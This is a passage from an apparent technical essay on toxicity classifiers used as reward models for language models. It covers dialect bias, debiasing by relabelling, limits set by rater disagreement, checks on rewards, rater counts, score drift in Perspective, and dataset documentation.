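The large effects in the top row come from artificial text. One translated answer reads "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and elsewhere the translation rules turn "types" into "tops" and "make" into "mac". A reward model may give such replies lower scores because they look full of spelling mistakes. Mire and colleagues didn't test standard English with a similar number of random misspellings, which would have shown how much of the penalty is due to dialect. The consistent penalty disappeared when people wrote the AAE, but those texts were mostly tweets, which are unlike the text a reward model normally scores.

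Yang's questions don't have this problem, but the gaps they reveal may hardly matter in training, where a penalty applied equally to every reply to the same question cancels out. The single-word test is weak evidence about dialect because the standard list includes words like "Calculate" and "regardless", which are odd answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, whatever one thinks of AAE.

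So dialect does affect general reward models, but these studies don't establish a consistent penalty on AAE as people write it. The most worrying result for users is the 4-point drop in accuracy, because training a chatbot with a reward model could then make it give AAE speakers worse answers. That result also depends on the artificial translations. Neither study tested a toxicity classifier, so neither shows whether the error from 2019 persists in those classifiers. A better test of reward models would have AAE speakers write the prompts and replies and choose between the replies themselves. They might not prefer replies in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

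### How well the remedies work

Relabelling has the best measured result. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, then used the translations to change 954 of 8,260 toxic labels to non-toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels flagged harmless AAE tweets less often than with any other method they tried, though its F1 fell by one point. Relabelling also helped somewhat on a separate set of tweets, where the other methods generally failed. The researchers agreed with only 84% of the label changes on average, so about 150 of the new labels may be wrong, and some of those could be on real abuse that the classifier now learns to accept.

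Telling raters about the dialect made them more lenient towards African American English (AAE), but Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on a reward is unknown. The method also relies on a program's guess about the dialect. Recruiting Black raters instead may not have the same effect, since later studies of raters' attitudes found no significant difference between Black and white raters in how offensive they found AAE. Those studies didn't ask whether the raters speak AAE, which might matter more than their race.

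Balancing the data means adding harmless examples of whatever the classifier wrongly treats as toxic. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training comments with the word "gay" are toxic. A classifier that relied only on that word would score such comments 0.30. Adding 2,000 harmless comments with the word would lower the score to 0.10. This should work for identity words, which most raters recognise as harmless in an ordinary sentence. It works less well for AAE if the raters themselves misjudge it, because they will mislabel the new tweets too. Xu and colleagues recommend better data collection but did not test it. Mire and colleagues warn that more AAE in the data would not remove biases a model had already learned from its original training text.

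## Checking the reward before relying on it

A classifier can match its test labels closely and still make a poor reward, because the test and training labels usually come from the same raters, who had the same instructions and lacked the same context. Four checks can reveal problems that agreement with the test labels does not. The first needs only human ratings, so a developer can run it before training anything.

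| Check | Failure it detects | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the best accuracy possible | Yes-or-no labels that many raters reject | Several ratings per text, with some people rating the same text twice |
| Report error by rater group and on texts that need context | Errors that cancel out or vanish in an average | Ratings by group, with and without context |
| Change one feature that shouldn't matter | A reward for avoiding a pronoun, dialect or language | Pairs of texts, and raters to confirm that the change is harmless |
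| Have new raters judge the trained model's outputs | Classifier errors that the model has learned to exploit | Fresh ratings, made with the prompt in view |

### How far disagreement limits accuracy

When raters sincerely disagree about a comment, any verdict on it is wrong for some of them. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this disagreement lowers a toxicity classifier's accuracy. This required first separating raters' stable views from slips, such as clicking the wrong button, which aren't real disagreement.

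Their method uses cases where the same person rated the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability f of differing from the one that person would usually give, the two answers conflict with probability

r = 2f(1 − f)

Researchers can observe r, and solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The Civil Comments data contain 100,696 repeat ratings, too few to estimate f for each comment, so the researchers grouped comments by toxic share. Where the share was between 55% and 60%, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.18.

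The next step is to work out what share of raters, s, hold the stable view that a comment is toxic. The observed toxic share p includes people with that view who didn't slip and people with the opposite view who did:

p = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f, so s = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the share after correcting for slips, s, is about 0.65. Even the best verdict is therefore wrong for about 35% of raters. Correcting for the same slip rate would lower the toxic share of the Chuckie line from 36.6% to about 29%.

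Gordon and colleagues then tested an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. It is perfect when scored against ordinary test labels, but when scored against individual raters' stable views, it had only a 73.4% chance of ranking a comment that someone found toxic above one that someone found harmless. The score of a real classifier, based on a popular design from Jigsaw's competition, fell from 97.3% to 72.6%. Raters' slips explain little of this, because leaving them in only lowered the imaginary classifier's score from 73.4% to 69.7%. The method also doesn't lower scores on every task. When the task was to choose the meaning of a word in a sentence, always giving the majority answer was still 99.7% accurate.

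The imaginary classifier caught only 49.4% of the stable "toxic" views, which is the most important figure for a reward. The rest were about comments whose majority label was "not toxic", so a reward built on majority labels would treat those comments as harmless.

A classifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts can score at most 73.4%. The paper describes this as the limit for any classifier, but one that gives graded scores, as most rewards do, can score higher. For example, suppose 0%, 40% and 80% of raters find three comments toxic. A classifier that gives the correct majority verdicts has a 78% chance of ranking a toxic judgement above a harmless one. If its scores instead equal the three shares, the chance is 87%.

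The method can also erase a small minority's view, because it counts all dissent as slips when fewer raters dissent than the estimated slip rate would produce. It removes only some of the noise. The researchers tested it on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, taking the person's most common answer as their stable view. The correction closed about a third of the gap between the ranking score based on single answers and the one based on stable views.

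For datasets without repeat ratings, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's answers from those of similar raters and treat answers that differ from the prediction as slips by the rater. On Civil Comments, this gave a more optimistic limit of 80.6%. The method works badly for people with consistent but unusual views, whom developers are already most likely to overlook.

### Errors that cancel out

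In an earlier example, 30% of group A and 90% of group B found a sentence toxic, and a pool with 20% of its raters from group B produced a score of 0.42. This score is 0.12 too high for group A and 0.48 too low for group B. Weighted by the size of each group, the average error is

0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 0

A developer who checks only the average error across all raters would find nothing wrong. The report on a classifier should therefore give the average error for each group of raters separately, with its sign, so that readers can see whether the scores are too high or too low by each group's standard.

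*ModelCitizens* is a useful template for the test data. It has about 40,000 ratings from 828 people in the United States, covering posts about eight identity groups. Three members of the group a post concerns and three outsiders rated each post, first without context and then with it. They judged whether the post would be toxic to the group it targets, so outsiders had to guess at reactions that members could report firsthand. Three ratings are too few to reveal much about a single post, but averages over hundreds of posts can show whether a classifier agrees more with members or with outsiders.

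Some comments get a different share of toxic ratings when raters can see the parent comment. These are too rare to affect overall accuracy, so the report also needs to show results for them on a separate line. It helps to split them by whether context raises or lowers that share. If the classifier scores harmless replies as too toxic, it discourages a model from quoting or objecting to abuse. If it scores toxic replies too low, it lets the model agree with abuse.

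### Changing one feature

Comparing groups shows that a classifier makes errors but not which feature of the text causes them. To find the cause, a developer can change one feature and score both versions. Researchers have done this by swapping "you" for "they" and by translating African American English into standard English. A developer can also translate text between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

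The average gap between versions shows the direction of the bias. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10, a hundred pairs are enough to measure the average to within about 0.02. Whether a gap of 0.05 matters depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Such a gap is minor when β is 0.1 but almost decisive when β is 0.01.

Raters should judge both texts in a sample of the pairs, because an edit that looks neutral may change how insulting a text is. The test should also include some edits that should raise the score, such as replacing a name with an insult. Otherwise, a classifier that scores every text 0.3 would pass.

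### New raters for the trained model's outputs

Training pushes a language model towards whatever the classifier scores well, including its mistakes, so the classifier that supplied the reward can't show whether the model has improved. A second classifier trained on the same labels is only a limited check. Hartmann and colleagues found this kind of circularity in some of the most influential resources in toxicity research. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, then graded the resulting models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of the 241 papers surveyed, but the test labels for toxicity usually came from the same rating scheme as its training data. Agreement with those labels shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme is sound.

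Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2021 by filtering their model's output with one classifier and scoring it with another. But they filtered their training data with Perspective because it best matched the later evaluation. Their human evaluation is a better example to follow. Raters saw both the prompt and the continuation, and judged whether the continuation added to any toxicity already in the prompt, so a rude prompt would not count against a polite reply. Raters also said whether the text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. Their answers would have revealed the gibberish GPT-2 produced when trained on toxicity alone.

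Sample length also matters. Earlier tests cut continuations off after 20 tokens, which often left too little text to judge and could shorten a harmless word so that it ended in "ass". Perspective's scores matched human judgments more closely when the continuations were longer.

Toxic outputs may be so rare after training that a random sample contains almost none. Welbl and colleagues therefore showed raters more of the high-scoring texts and corrected for this afterwards. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies and the classifier flags 200. Raters judge 100 of the flagged replies and find 20 toxic, then judge 1,000 of the others and find 10 toxic. The estimated number of toxic replies is

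200 × 20/100 + 9,800 × 10/1,000 = 40 + 98 = 138

In this example, the classifier passed most of the toxic replies. A developer who asked people to check only the flagged replies would have missed these toxic replies.

Yue and Vance have developed a more efficient version of this idea, called Threadsafe, for measuring trends in toxicity. An AI rater scores every comment, a randomised procedure picks the comments for which human labels would be most informative, and those labels are used to correct the estimate. Because each comment's chance of selection is known, the AI rater's errors don't bias the result. In simulations on comments that people had already labelled, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity that appeared in Claude Haiku 5.5's ratings of deeper replies. Most of those labels combine at least four ratings, so a thousand labels represent several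 thousand individual ratings.

### How many raters each text needs

If a proportion s of a large population would call a text toxic, and n of them rate it, the standard error of the measured toxic share is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

| Raters per text | Error when half find it toxic | Error when a tenth find it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
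| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A measured share usually falls within two standard errors of the true one. With four raters and an evenly divided population, that range runs from 0 to 1, so the ratings barely narrow down the true share. With 25 raters, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Many datasets have far fewer raters per text. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that projects mostly used two raters per text when they assigned each text to only some of their raters. Where every rater judged every text, the largest number was seven.

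Having few ratings per text is less of a problem in training than in testing, because a classifier in training can average over many similar comments. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per text are too few for a test set, which is used to check whether the score is right. They ran simulations fitted to several datasets, including the survey by Kumar and colleagues, to find when a test could reliably distinguish a model that perfectly imitates the raters from a slightly worse one. If the test measures how far each model's score is from the average rating, 1,000 texts need at least 25 ratings each. At the six cents Madhyastha and colleagues paid for judging a comment in context, those 25,000 ratings would cost $1,500.

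The best split between texts and raters depends on the measure. More ratings per text helped most when the measure was distance from the average rating, which is closest to what a graded reward needs. More texts helped most when the measure was the number of texts on which one model beats the other.

These simulations treat every rating as coming from a different person. In practice each person rates many texts, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, redid the analysis to account for this. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, the same few people rated each batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 1,000 for average error, and from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy against the most popular answer. Most purposes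 would require more ratings than this, because the worse model in the comparison had 30% of its answers changed at random, which made the difference between the models easier to detect.

Rating more texts doesn't make up for having too few raters. Suppose raters' overall strictness varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example of two groups. If three people judge every output, the measured rate of toxicity has a standard error of at least 20/√3, or about 12 points, however many texts they read. With 49 people, the number Welbl and colleagues used, the minimum would be about 3 points if they shared the work equally. A comparison of two models has less error if the same people rate both, since a strict rater then raises both rates.

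### Scores that change over time

A reward or test can also change without its users editing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models. Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings toxic when it first scored them, by September 2020, and 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime and did not announce every update.

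The changes affected published comparisons. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had scored the toxicity of 37 language models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's release, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models, which shifted 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

They also rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each opening, averaged across openings, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Researchers often score their own method's outputs but copy their rivals' results from older papers, so a shift of this size could have made a new method look clearly successful even if it achieved no improvement.

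Some of the updates corrected obvious mistakes. Perspective gave "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" a score of 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023. Freezing a classifier makes results comparable, but it also preserves errors like the 0.84 score. A developer can freeze the version for each training run and then replace it deliberately, rescoring old outputs and repeating the four checks.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the model's outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring. They also want benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring as well.

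Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of 5.9 million Perspective scores, which later work can use as a fixed baseline. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. This helps in interpreting older papers, though a difference may mean the new classifier is better. The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

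### What the documentation must state

Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. If Perspective scores a dialect too harshly, the cause could be who the raters were, what instructions they received or which texts they saw, and outsiders can't tell which from the public record. The table lists what a dataset's documentation needs to include for others to interpret a reward built on that dataset.

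| What to document | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The exact question, definitions, worked examples and answer key of any screening test | Whether the labels express opinions or apply a rule |
| How many raters took part, how the project recruited them, their relevant backgrounds and beliefs, and why it removed any | Whose judgement the reward represents |
| Whether raters saw the parent comment, the thread or the speaker | Whether the score can depend on a prompt |
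| Every rating, with an anonymous number for each rater | How opinion divided, and how other weights would change the labels |
| The treatment of ties and "unsure" answers, and any cut-off | What a score of 0.4 means |
| How and when the project collected the texts | Whether the score will run too high on ordinary text |

The definition of toxicity also needs evidence. Toxic comments are usually defined as those likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic content was removed. Raters who apply this definition are guessing whether people would leave, so their labels aren't evidence that anyone did.

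Hartmann and colleagues set ten requirements for a replacement for Perspective. Those for the classifier itself include a citable version number, a stated scope, results for each language, and scores that reflect how much people agree. In their assessment, no available classifier has both a pinned version and a clear statement of what it measures, though they ran no tests of their own.

Schouten and colleagues document their raters in detail in ToxiREX, a dataset of Reddit comments rated with the thread in view. For each of the 17 raters, they list a position or degree programme and any experience of seeing toxic language or being its target. Eleven had never been targets, including everyone who rated the Dutch comments. Kumar and colleagues found that targets of abuse tend to rate comments more strictly, so readers can take the raters' experience into account when they interpret the labels.

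With only three raters per language, though, coworkers could probably recognise some of the people in that list. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that publishing raters' demographics puts more personal data in circulation. Broader categories would protect raters better but make it harder to check the reward's errors for each group.
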